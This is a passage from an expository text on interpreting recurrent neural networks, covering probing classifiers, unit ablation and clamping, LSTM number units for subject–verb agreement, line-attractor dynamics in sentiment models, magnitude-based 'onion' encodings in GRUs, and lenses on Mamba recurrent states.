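Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which had been trained beforehand on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors, accuracy fell to 62.9% and 63.9%. The two figures were still close, so whether the task required tense made little difference to how much information about it the LSTM kept.

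Ravichander and colleagues also ran a cleaner experiment with strings of letters. They trained a network to detect whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and inserted a *c*, which was irrelevant to the answer, into half of the strings at random. A classifier could still detect the *c* from the hidden state with accuracy far above chance. An LSTM's state changes with every token, and nothing in this training forces the network to erase the change. Smaller hidden layers held less of this information, while their accuracy on the task stayed the same. Large layers, such as one with 4,096 units, may therefore contain a lot of information that the network never uses.

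A failed classifier can be more informative than a successful one. If a suitable classifier can't find a property in the state, the network probably isn't using that property, but finding it doesn't show whether the network uses it.

A network can also hold the right information and still make the wrong prediction. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained a bidirectional LSTM to restore missing word endings in Basque, where verbs agree with several parts of the sentence. Even when the network predicted the wrong ending, classifiers could largely recover the information needed for the right one from its hidden state.

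### Removing a unit or setting its value

Ablation and clamping both override a unit's activation while the network runs, so the processing of every later token depends on the changed value. Ablation normally sets the activation to zero, while clamping sets it to a value chosen to test the hypothesis, such as the −1 and +1 that Radford and colleagues used on the disputed sentiment unit.

In an LSTM, overriding the hidden state $h$ at one token can have a different effect from overriding the cell state $c$. In the "not good ," example, the cell stores 0.931 at "not", but the hidden state is only 0.073. Setting $h$ to zero at "not" changes little because the cell keeps its value, and with the same gate values the hidden state still reaches 0.650 at "good". Setting $c$ to zero at "not" erases the stored value, and the hidden state at "good" falls to 0.009. Holding either at zero for the whole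 text has the same effect, because the unit then sends nothing to the rest of the network. A GRU has only $h$, so overriding it always changes the memory.

Setting a unit to zero could cause errors even if the unit carries no information. If a unit stays near −0.9 in every sentence, for example, the rest of the network has adjusted to that constant. Replacing the activation with the unit's average avoids this problem, but Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that using the average did more damage than using zero in image networks. That result may not carry over to LSTMs, because the units in those image networks were off at zero and could not go below it, whereas zero is the middle of the range for an LSTM's hidden state.

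Minimal pairs provide a better replacement value. To test whether a unit carries the number of the subject, one can run the network on "the boy near the cars" but give the unit the value it has in "the boys near the cars". If the network now prefers "greet" to "greets", the unit's value affects the choice of verb form. The network produces the replacement value itself, though the combination with the other units may still be unusual. Researchers who study transformers call this method activation patching.

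A large drop in accuracy after removing a unit doesn't show what the unit does, so it helps to include tasks that the removal shouldn't affect. If removing a "plural unit" also ruins the network's predictions of commas, the label is probably wrong or incomplete.

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) combined a classifier with an intervention to study an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, which other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. The model preferred the correct verb form in 78.1% of test sentences with a long gap between subject and verb. Classifiers trained to predict the verb's number from the second layer's cell state were right 91% of the time when the LSTM chose the correct verb, and 65% when it chose the wrong one. This difference in accuracy began at the subject, before any other noun could interfere.

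So they intervened there:

1. Stop the LSTM after it has read the subject.
2. Use the classifier to predict the verb's number from the hidden and cell states.
3. Change the states slightly, in the direction that moves the classifier's prediction towards the correct number.
4. Let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence as usual.

The share of correct verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, which removes a third of the errors. On sentences made meaningless by swapping in random words of the same type, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. The probabilities of the other words hardly changed. These results show that the classifier had found something that influences the verb, which its accuracy alone can't show. They aren't evidence that the LSTM has become better at grammar, because the intervention uses the correct answer. The intervention also changed whole layers, so it doesn't show which units matter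 most.

### Two units that carry number from subject to verb

To answer this question for the same LSTM, Lakretz and colleagues measured the share of sentences in which the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the test. In a sentence beginning "the boy near the cars", the second noun makes the task harder because a network that follows the latest noun will choose "greet" instead of "greets".

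Two second-layer units stood out from the others. Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. In the table, a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence begins | Full network | Without unit 776 (plural) | Without unit 988 (singular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100% | – | – |
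| the boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Guessing between the two verb forms would give 50% accuracy, so removing one unit leaves the network barely able to track whether the subject is singular or plural when the nouns differ in number. The network did not need either unit in short sentences, which shows that these units only carry number across intervening words.

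The pattern of errors is more convincing than their size, because a unit the network needed for some other purpose would be unlikely to affect only plural or only singular subjects. Lakretz and colleagues also replicated their main findings in networks with different random starts and settings, so the mechanism isn't specific to one network.

On sentences from a Wikipedia test set, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. The singular unit's importance was apparent only on the constructed sentences, half of which had singular subjects.

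The plots explain how the units carry the information. Lakretz and colleagues averaged the cell state and the gates over all sentences of each type and drew one curve per type, with bars for the variation between sentences. For "the boy near the cars", the singular unit does roughly the following:

| | At "boy" | At "near the" | At "cars" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | near 0: clears old contents | near 1: keeps the value | near 1: keeps the value |
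| Input gate | open: stores the number | mostly closed | closed: ignores "cars" |
| Cell state | becomes strongly negative | stays negative | stays negative |
| Output gate | not important yet | not important yet | open: passes the number on |

The output gate has to open at "cars" because the network predicts the verb there. When the subject is plural, the plural unit goes through the same steps, and the singular unit's input gate doesn't open in this way. This is probably why removing one of the units harms predictions for only one kind of subject.

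The real curves match this pattern except that the input gate doesn't close completely at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "boy scout", in which the second noun carries the number.

A plot of the cell state can't show which verb form the unit favours, so they also checked its output weights. The weights to singular and plural verb forms fall into two separate groups with opposite signs. As an example with invented values, suppose the singular unit has a hidden state of −0.8 at "cars", with weights of −2 to "greets" and +2 to "greet". It adds 1.6 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 1.6 from that of "greet". The difference of 3.2 multiplies the odds of "greets" over "greet" by $e^{3.2} \approx 25$. Two arbitrary units showed no such separation.

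### A unit that tells the others when to remember

A number unit has to hold its value until the verb, however many words intervene, so something must control its gates. Lakretz and colleagues looked for this control in units that track sentence structure. They trained a linear model to predict how many phrases were open at each word, using sentences in which this count didn't simply grow with position. The linear model explained 85% of the variation in the count on new sentences, and a few units had unusually large weights. Because weights can mislead when units are correlated, they also removed these units as a group. In most of the tasks with a noun between subject and verb, this reduced accuracy more than it did for 1,000 random groups of the same size.

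One of these units, 1150, has a particularly clear curve. Its cell state rises after the subject, stays high until the main verb and then drops abruptly. This happens even when another clause with its own verb comes in between, so the drop isn't simply a response to the next verb.

The recurrent weights connect this curve to the number units. Lakretz and colleagues scaled each weight by the largest activation of the unit it comes from, then counted how many standard deviations it lay from the average of all the weights into the same gate:

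| Weight from unit 1150 to | Plural unit | Singular unit |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

Unit 1150 is positive between subject and verb, which pushes the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. The number units therefore keep their values when new nouns appear. After the verb, unit 1150 turns negative and pushes the gates the other way, so the number units can store the next subject's number. The gate plots, the weights and the ablations all support this explanation.

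The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. Removing it alone didn't have a comparable effect, and Lakretz and colleagues tested its influence by examining weights, not by changing its value. The obvious next step would be to clamp unit 1150 at a negative value during "near the cars", which should make the number units store the plural and the network give "greet" a higher probability than "greets".

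They used classifiers to test where else the network stores number. A classifier trained on the cell state of either number unit at the subject still worked at the following words. One trained on the rest of the network worked for a few words, but at "cars" its score fell to zero, meaning it reliably gave the wrong answer, because the other units had switched to the number of the new noun. Removing ten of these short-range units reduced accuracy on the simple sentences, which explains why removing a single unit had no effect there.

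The number units almost always encode the correct number, even when the network predicts the wrong verb. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the short-range units interfere in those cases. A perfect curve for unit 988 therefore doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, and someone who plotted only sentences that the network gets wrong might conclude that the unit has no effect.

### Predicting a failure

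The best use of a mechanism is to predict something that nobody has seen yet. With just one unit for singular and one for plural, the network should have trouble remembering two subjects at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this on an LSTM trained on Italian, after finding number units there too and extending the analysis to grammatical gender. They give this English example:

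"The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers."

The network has to match "boys" with "know" and, between them, "father" with "watches". If "boys" has already occupied the number units, the network should get the inner pair wrong and the outer pair right. This is surprising because the outer words are further apart, so a network that simply forgot old words would get the outer pair wrong first.

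As predicted, the network failed on the inner pair, doing worse than chance, but not on the outer pair. Italian speakers who looked for agreement errors in similar sentences also found the inner pair harder, but they stayed above chance. The network's failure is much stronger evidence than results on new sentences of the original kind, because the prediction came from the proposed mechanism and contradicted the most obvious alternative. Proving that the number units cause the failure would still require showing that changing their values in the nested sentences changes the errors.

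### Selective units that the network can do without

The number units respond selectively and matter to the network, but selectivity and importance don't always go together. Morcos and colleagues tested the connection in three networks that classify images: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs and a 50-layer residual network for the large ImageNet collection. None of them was recurrent or processed text.

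They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.8 for pictures of dogs and 0.2 for everything else scores 0.6. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's errors grew. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, the output of one detector applied across the image.

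Highly selective units were no more important than others. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from removal was 0.095. In the 11-layer network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though this came mainly from the early layers. Selective units were no more important in the ImageNet network either. Measuring selectivity by mutual information instead, which can also be high for units that respond to several classes, gave similar results.

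Morcos and colleagues conclude that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading. They add that they measured selectivity for classes and that the results might differ for features. The units in LSTM plots mostly respond to features such as quotation marks, word endings or plural subjects, so the study doesn't apply to them directly.

Their formula doesn't transfer to LSTMs either. It is meant for activations that can't be negative, like those of their units. For an LSTM unit that averages +0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the others, the denominator is zero. Repeating the study on an LSTM would require using mutual information or the difference between the averages instead.

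In the LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues, each of the ten short-range units accurately encodes the subject's number while the network processes the subject. Their output weights also separate singular from plural verbs, as do those of the number units, 776 and 988. Yet removing any one short-range unit does little damage, while removing unit 776 or 988 brings the network's accuracy close to chance. A heat map of the states at "boy" and "boys" would show that all twelve units distinguish singular from plural, but not which two the network can't replace.

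## When information is spread across many units

Removing the plural and singular units was so informative because each carried one property. A network can encode a property just as exactly across many units, with none dedicated to it. Plots of individual units then don't show the property, no matter how many are drawn.

### Two units and a rotation

In an invented example, two units process the sentence "the film was not good at all". Every token from "not" onwards is negated, and the network has to keep track of that.

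| | the | film | was | not | good | at | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Unit 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Unit 1 − unit 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Neither unit's curve shows a distinctive change at "not". Unit 1 has the value 0.2 both at "the", before the negation, and at "all", inside it, and unit 2 has the value −0.4 at both "film" and "at". No threshold on either unit separates the negated tokens from the others, but a threshold on the difference between the two units separates them without error.

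When one unit is plotted against the other, the seven states lie on two parallel diagonal lines, one for each answer. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates $(h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The first is −0.14 up to "was" and +0.14 from "not" onwards, and the second contains all the remaining variation.

The rotation neither adds nor removes information. If a rotation matrix $R$ is applied to both the state $h$ and the output weights $w$, the prediction also stays the same, because $(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h$. So the output layer does not favor putting negation in a unit of its own. The gates may do so, because they scale each unit separately. Radford and colleagues tried to explain the sentiment unit in the same way.

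A signal spread across more units is harder to see in any single unit's curve. Suppose a layer of 400 units marks negation by moving its state a distance of 1 in a direction that all the units share equally. Each unit then changes by only $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. If unrelated fluctuations in each unit have a standard deviation of 0.2, the change in a single curve is only a quarter of the noise. The weighted sum of all 400 units that measures movement along the shared direction changes by 1, and its noise is still 0.2 if the units fluctuate independently.

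*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), which presents a visualisation tool, describes the relationship between hidden units and words as many-to-many. For each pair of unit and word, the tool scores how much the unit is expected to change when the network reads the word. Because each score covers only one unit, it would miss a property that shows only in the difference between two units.

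A linear diagnostic classifier would find the negation direction in the example, with weights of +1 and −1, but someone must first choose the property and label the tokens. Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. In the example, the first direction is close to the sum of the two units, and the negation direction accounts for only about 7% of the variance, so keeping just the first direction would discard negation.

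### A running total kept on a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues plotted every hidden unit of a full-size LSTM sentiment classifier over the first 150 tokens of a positive and a negative review. They found the curves "inscrutable" and instead studied how the whole hidden state moved.

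Their method relies on fixed points, which are states that the network's update leaves unchanged. If a recurrent network repeatedly receives a blank input (a vector of zeros), its state usually drifts for a while and then settles at one. A line attractor is a row of fixed points. A state pushed off the line returns within a few tokens, but a state moved along the line stays in its new place, much as a ball does in a level gutter. A line attractor is a good way to store a running total because the position along the line can take any value and neutral words don't disturb it.

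They looked for such a line in four steps:

1. They ran the trained network on 1,000 test reviews, pooled all the hidden states and applied PCA.
2. They searched for fixed points. Starting from states the network had visited, a program adjusted the state $h$ to make $q = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$ as small as possible, where $F$ is the network's update and $N$ the number of units. They kept the states with $q$ below $10^{-8}$, about 500 for each type of network.
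3. Near each fixed point $h^*$, they replaced the update with a linear approximation:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J^{\text{rec}}(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J^{\text{inp}} x_t$$

4. They split $J^{\text{rec}}$ into directions that each shrink by a constant factor $\lambda$ per token, and converted each factor into a time constant, $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$. After $\tau$ tokens, 37% of a disturbance remains.

The matrix $J^{\text{rec}}$ describes how a small change in the old state affects the new one, and $J^{\text{inp}}$ describes how the current word changes the state.

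In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three PCA directions covered about 90% of the variance, far fewer than in an untrained network. The fixed points lay along a single curve that lined up with the output weights, so the position on the curve largely decides the prediction. Changes along the curve faded with a time constant of around 1,000 tokens. The next two directions had time constants of around 100, and the rest faded faster. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. Over that length, a change along the curve keeps about 84% of its size, while a change in the next two directions keeps about 17%.

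Positive words pushed the state towards one end of the line, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. Hundreds of curves therefore reduce, approximately, to one equation:

$$\theta_t \approx \theta_{t-1} + v(x_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the position on the line and $v(x_t)$ is the current word's effect on it, which is positive for "delicious", negative for "mediocre" and near zero for "the". A single unit's curve is hard to read because it mixes this movement with short-lived reactions to recent words, in proportions that differ from unit to unit.

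Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated the analysis on four types of network and three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The update-gate network in the table is another gated design. The bag-of-words model adds up a weight for each word, ignoring word order.

| Test accuracy | Yelp | IMDB | Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
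| Ungated | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update-gate | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

They found a line attractor in nearly every case, although the ungated network on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. The accuracies fit the idea that these networks mostly count positive and negative words. On IMDB, the model that only counts these words beats all four networks.

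The linear approximation is good for one token, with an error of around 10%, but the errors build up, so an LSTM that runs on the approximation alone classifies reviews much worse than the real one. The analysis also doesn't explain the gated networks' lead of about two points on Yelp, because a pure count can't handle "not bad". The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that some unknown mechanism handles negation.

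### "Not" and "very" as detours from the line

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for that mechanism in the GRU trained on Yelp. When they shuffled the words of each review, the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, to near that of a bag-of-words model, so its advantage over that model comes from word order.

They first built a toy language with known rules. Its words had values from −2 to 2, one modifier doubled the value of the next word, and another reversed the sign of the next four. A GRU trained to keep the running total stored it on a line attractor. Each modifier pushed the state off the line, for one token after the doubling word and four after the reversing word. While the state was off the line, the same word had a different effect, because a GRU's gates and candidate depend on the previous state.

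For the Yelp network, they took the 10,000 most common words and measured how much each one changed the network's response to whatever came next. Most changed it very little. The words above a cut-off that they call arbitrary included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious ones such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning".

The detours these words cause lie almost entirely in a plane, with two directions covering 96.2% of their variance. Negators lie on one side of the plane and intensifiers on the other. The original PCA did not show this plane because the detours are too small and brief to appear in its top two directions, much as in the two-unit example.

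After "extremely" or "not", the state returned to the line within 5 to 10 tokens. The average time constants were 2.6 tokens in one direction of the plane and 4.3 in the other. The paper says modifiers have effects lasting "tens of tokens", which seems high, since at these rates only 2% and 10% of the two effects would remain after ten tokens.

To check the explanation, they added it to the bag-of-words model. Each word got extra weights that apply only after a modifier and fade with distance. Suppose "good" has an ordinary weight of +1 and a weight of −1.8 after "not", and that the effect fades with a time constant of 4.3. These values are invented:

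| Where "good" appears | Share of the effect left | Contribution of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| No "not" before it | 0 | +1.00 |
| 1 token after "not" | 0.79 | −0.43 |
| 3 tokens after "not" | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 10 tokens after "not" | 0.10 | +0.82 |

With 400 modifier words and separate weights for the beginning and end of a review, this model scored 95.63% on Yelp. In this study, the plain bag-of-words model scored 93.57% and the GRU 95.84%, so the additions closed about 90% of the gap between them.

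At every token, they also removed the part of the GRU's state that lay in the modifier directions. This lowered accuracy about as much as shuffling the words did, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. With the modifier directions removed, the network still added up positive and negative words in example sentences but no longer responded to "not" or "extremely".

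This extends Wang and colleagues' forget-gate account more than it contradicts it. In the invented two-cell example, "not" raised cells P and N equally, which left the prediction, P − N, at zero. That step is at right angles to the direction the output layer uses, so it is a detour from the line. The forget gate's response to "good" is then one way the detour can change a word's effect.

The later study is larger, covering thousands of words in a full-size network, and it treats negators and intensifiers as variations of one mechanism. The effect can last several tokens and doesn't require a dedicated "negation unit". An LSTM gave very similar results. Unlike the two-unit plots, the later study doesn't show which gates produce the effect.

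This GRU started from a learned vector rather than from zero. That vector lay off the line in the direction of the intensifiers, so the first words of a review counted for more. Cancelling this shift lowered accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews, but anyone who records such a network from a zero state will get the wrong curves for the opening words.

### More than two answers

A line suits a choice between positive and negative, but intent detection has more possible answers. The network must identify what a user wants from a request such as "Play twenties on Groove Shark". In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained ungated networks, GRUs and LSTMs on SNIPS, a dataset of 14,484 requests spread evenly over seven intents. Most of the networks had 10 to 20 units.

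Each sentence was plotted as a path in the first two or three PCA directions, with one point per token. The paths start together and move to different outer regions, one for each intent. The final states form seven compact clusters, and the output weights for each intent point almost exactly at its cluster. With 20 units, the GRU and the ungated network needed four directions to cover 95% of the variance, and the LSTM needed five. Earlier work on text classification had suggested six, one fewer than the number of classes.

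The fixed points here don't form a simple line. A GRU with 16 units had three stable fixed points and four saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. Since there are seven intents, the clusters can't each have a stable point. The numbers of stable and saddle points also changed with the size and type of network, so this structure seems less universal than the line attractor. The paper lists fixed points only for ungated networks and GRUs.

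A second dataset, ATIS, shows why the output weights matter as much as the paths. It contains requests about air travel, and 73.7% of the examples have the same intent, "flight". A GRU with 64 units got 93.7% of the test requests right but did badly on many of the rare intents. The table shows F1 for four intents. Separation runs from −1 to 1 and is high when an intent's final states form their own cluster. Alignment is 1 when the output weights point straight at the centre of those states.

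| Intent | Training examples | Separation | Alignment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 3,666 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| aircraft | 81 | −0.13 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| flight number | 12 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| meal | 6 | −0.21 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

Requests for a flight number form a cluster about as distinct as the one for "flight", but the output weights don't pick it out. From a plot of the hidden state alone, a reader would think the network handles this intent well. The test set has only eight such requests, so the exact F1 means little, but the mismatch between the cluster and the output weights is a plausible reason for the failure.

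### One direction, several magnitudes

All the methods so far assume that a property corresponds to a direction. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found GRUs for which this assumption fails. The networks read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols, then had to repeat them in order. Networks with 48 to 1,024 units all learned the task, and the smallest reached 95% accuracy.

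The first hypothesis was that each position in the sequence has its own directions in the hidden state. The researchers trained a rotation of the final hidden state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then replaced one position's coordinates with those from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated the original sequence with only the token at that position changed. The second hypothesis was that the directions represent pairs of neighbouring tokens.

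| Accuracy of the swaps, by number of units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of directions per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One set of directions per pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Same directions, different magnitudes | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Both hypotheses failed for the two smallest networks, so the researchers plotted the update gates. In a network with 1,024 units, individual gates shut sharply at different positions, which freezes a different group of units for each token. In the network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together. That suggested the third hypothesis, that the network stores every token in the same directions but each at a smaller magnitude than the one before.

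A single invented unit illustrates this. Its candidate is +1 for token A and −1 for token B, and its update gate is 0.70, 0.20 and 0.06 at three successive tokens. In this paper's convention, a gate near 1 overwrites the state. The first token's share of the final state is therefore $0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.94 = 0.53$, the second's is $0.20 \times 0.94 = 0.19$ and the third's is 0.06.

| Sequence | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
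|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final activation | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.28 | −0.40 | −0.66 | −0.78 |

The unit has a different value for each of the eight sequences, so its value identifies the whole sequence. Its sign gives the first token. But the third token alternates between A and B throughout the table, so neither a threshold nor a linear classifier can recover it from this unit.

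The network can still read the sequence by removing one layer at a time. The value 0.40 is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting A's contribution of 0.53 leaves −0.13, which is negative, so the second token is B. Removing B's contribution of −0.19 leaves 0.06, so the third is A. A real GRU can do this because it receives each token it produces as its next input and can use that input to cancel the token's contribution. Csordás and colleagues call these layered encodings "onion representations".

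To test the idea on the trained networks, they learned one vector per symbol and a scale for each position, then replaced one token with another by adding the scaled difference between their vectors. This worked 87% of the time with 64 units. When they fixed two of the terms that set the scale, it worked 21% of the time.

A linear classifier trained to read the whole sequence from the final state of the 64-unit networks failed, and so did a more flexible one with a hidden layer. Only classifiers that removed the tokens one by one succeeded. These GRUs depended on information that the first two classifiers couldn't find, so a classifier's failure is weaker evidence than it might seem that a network lacks some information.

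It isn't clear how common storage by magnitude is outside artificial tasks like this one. It suits a network that has to recall items in order, but not one that needs to look up any item at any time. The larger networks had room for separate directions and used them. Csordás and colleagues argue, without testing it, that large language models may face similar pressure because they have to fit a huge number of features into comparatively small vectors.

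### Newer recurrent language models

Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly with state-space models in mind, a newer family of recurrent networks. The best known is Mamba, introduced by Gu and Dao in 2023. Like an LSTM, it carries a state from token to token and can keep or discard information depending on the input. According to *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025), this lets the model emphasise some tokens while irrelevant information fades quickly from its hidden state. State-space models are in current use; NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, for example, combines Mamba-2 layers with attention. Two other recent designs, xLSTM and RWKV, also carry a state forward, but the studies below concern Mamba.

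People often plot a transformer's attention scores to see which earlier tokens it draws on, but Mamba doesn't compute attention scores. *LaTIM* (2025) rewrites the computations of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 so that each layer's output splits into contributions from individual tokens. Contextual decomposition has a similar aim for LSTMs. The resulting LaTIM plot shows tokens against tokens rather than units against tokens.

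*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) comes closer to plotting a hidden state. It uses a lens, a method that translates a model's internal vectors into concepts a person can read. One of its prompts asks what the US state with the Space Needle borders to the north. To answer, a model has to work out that the state is Washington, which the prompt never mentions. Such a concept could be in the recurrent state, which passes from token to token, or in the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer at a single token.

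In every group of tests on Mamba-2, a lens on the recurrent state recovered concepts better than the baselines, including one on the residual stream. Reading both together worked better than reading the residual stream alone in at least five of six groups for every Mamba model tested. Some information is therefore easier to read from the recurrent state than from the residual stream. An LSTM has a similar division between its cell state and hidden state.

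### What a plot of single units still adds

The rotation argument applies much better to hidden states than to gates. A forget gate multiplies one unit's cell value, so rotating the axes would destroy its meaning. This helps explain why a gate plot could reveal storage by magnitude when two searches for directions in the hidden state had failed. The plot showed all the gates together and required no training or labels.

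Single units can also have clear roles when a network's state is analyzed as a whole. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained ungated networks on random noise to imitate a process that jumps unpredictably between hidden states, each with its own probabilities for three possible outputs. A trained network settled at one fixed point without noise, but with noise its state circled between regions where it changed slowly, crossing quickly from one to the next.

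In a network with 150 units, two groups of three "kick neurons" received input that was strongly negative in the slow regions, close to zero at their edge and positive during a crossing between regions. These units output nothing when their input is below zero, so near the edge a little noise is enough to switch them on. Silencing them trapped the state in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. Comparable changes to other units did not disrupt switching between regions. PCA located the regions and the crossings, but the explanation of what starts a crossing came from individual units and their weights.

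Individual units may be more useful for understanding modern language models than the search for directions suggests. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break up a model's activations into directions with clearer meanings. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the units in a model's feed-forward layers give equally sparse descriptions. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 of these units were enough to control the model's behaviour. That is far more than the two number units in the LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues, but few enough to plot in a single heat map. The result doesn't transfer directly to an LSTM's hidden state, which carries information from token to token, because feed-forward layers process each token separately.

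Once PCA or a classifier has given a direction, its curve can be plotted below those of the units and gates on the same page. For "the film was not good at all", the curve for unit 1 minus unit 2 would step up at "not". In a real network, any gate whose value changes at the same token would be a good first candidate for ablation.
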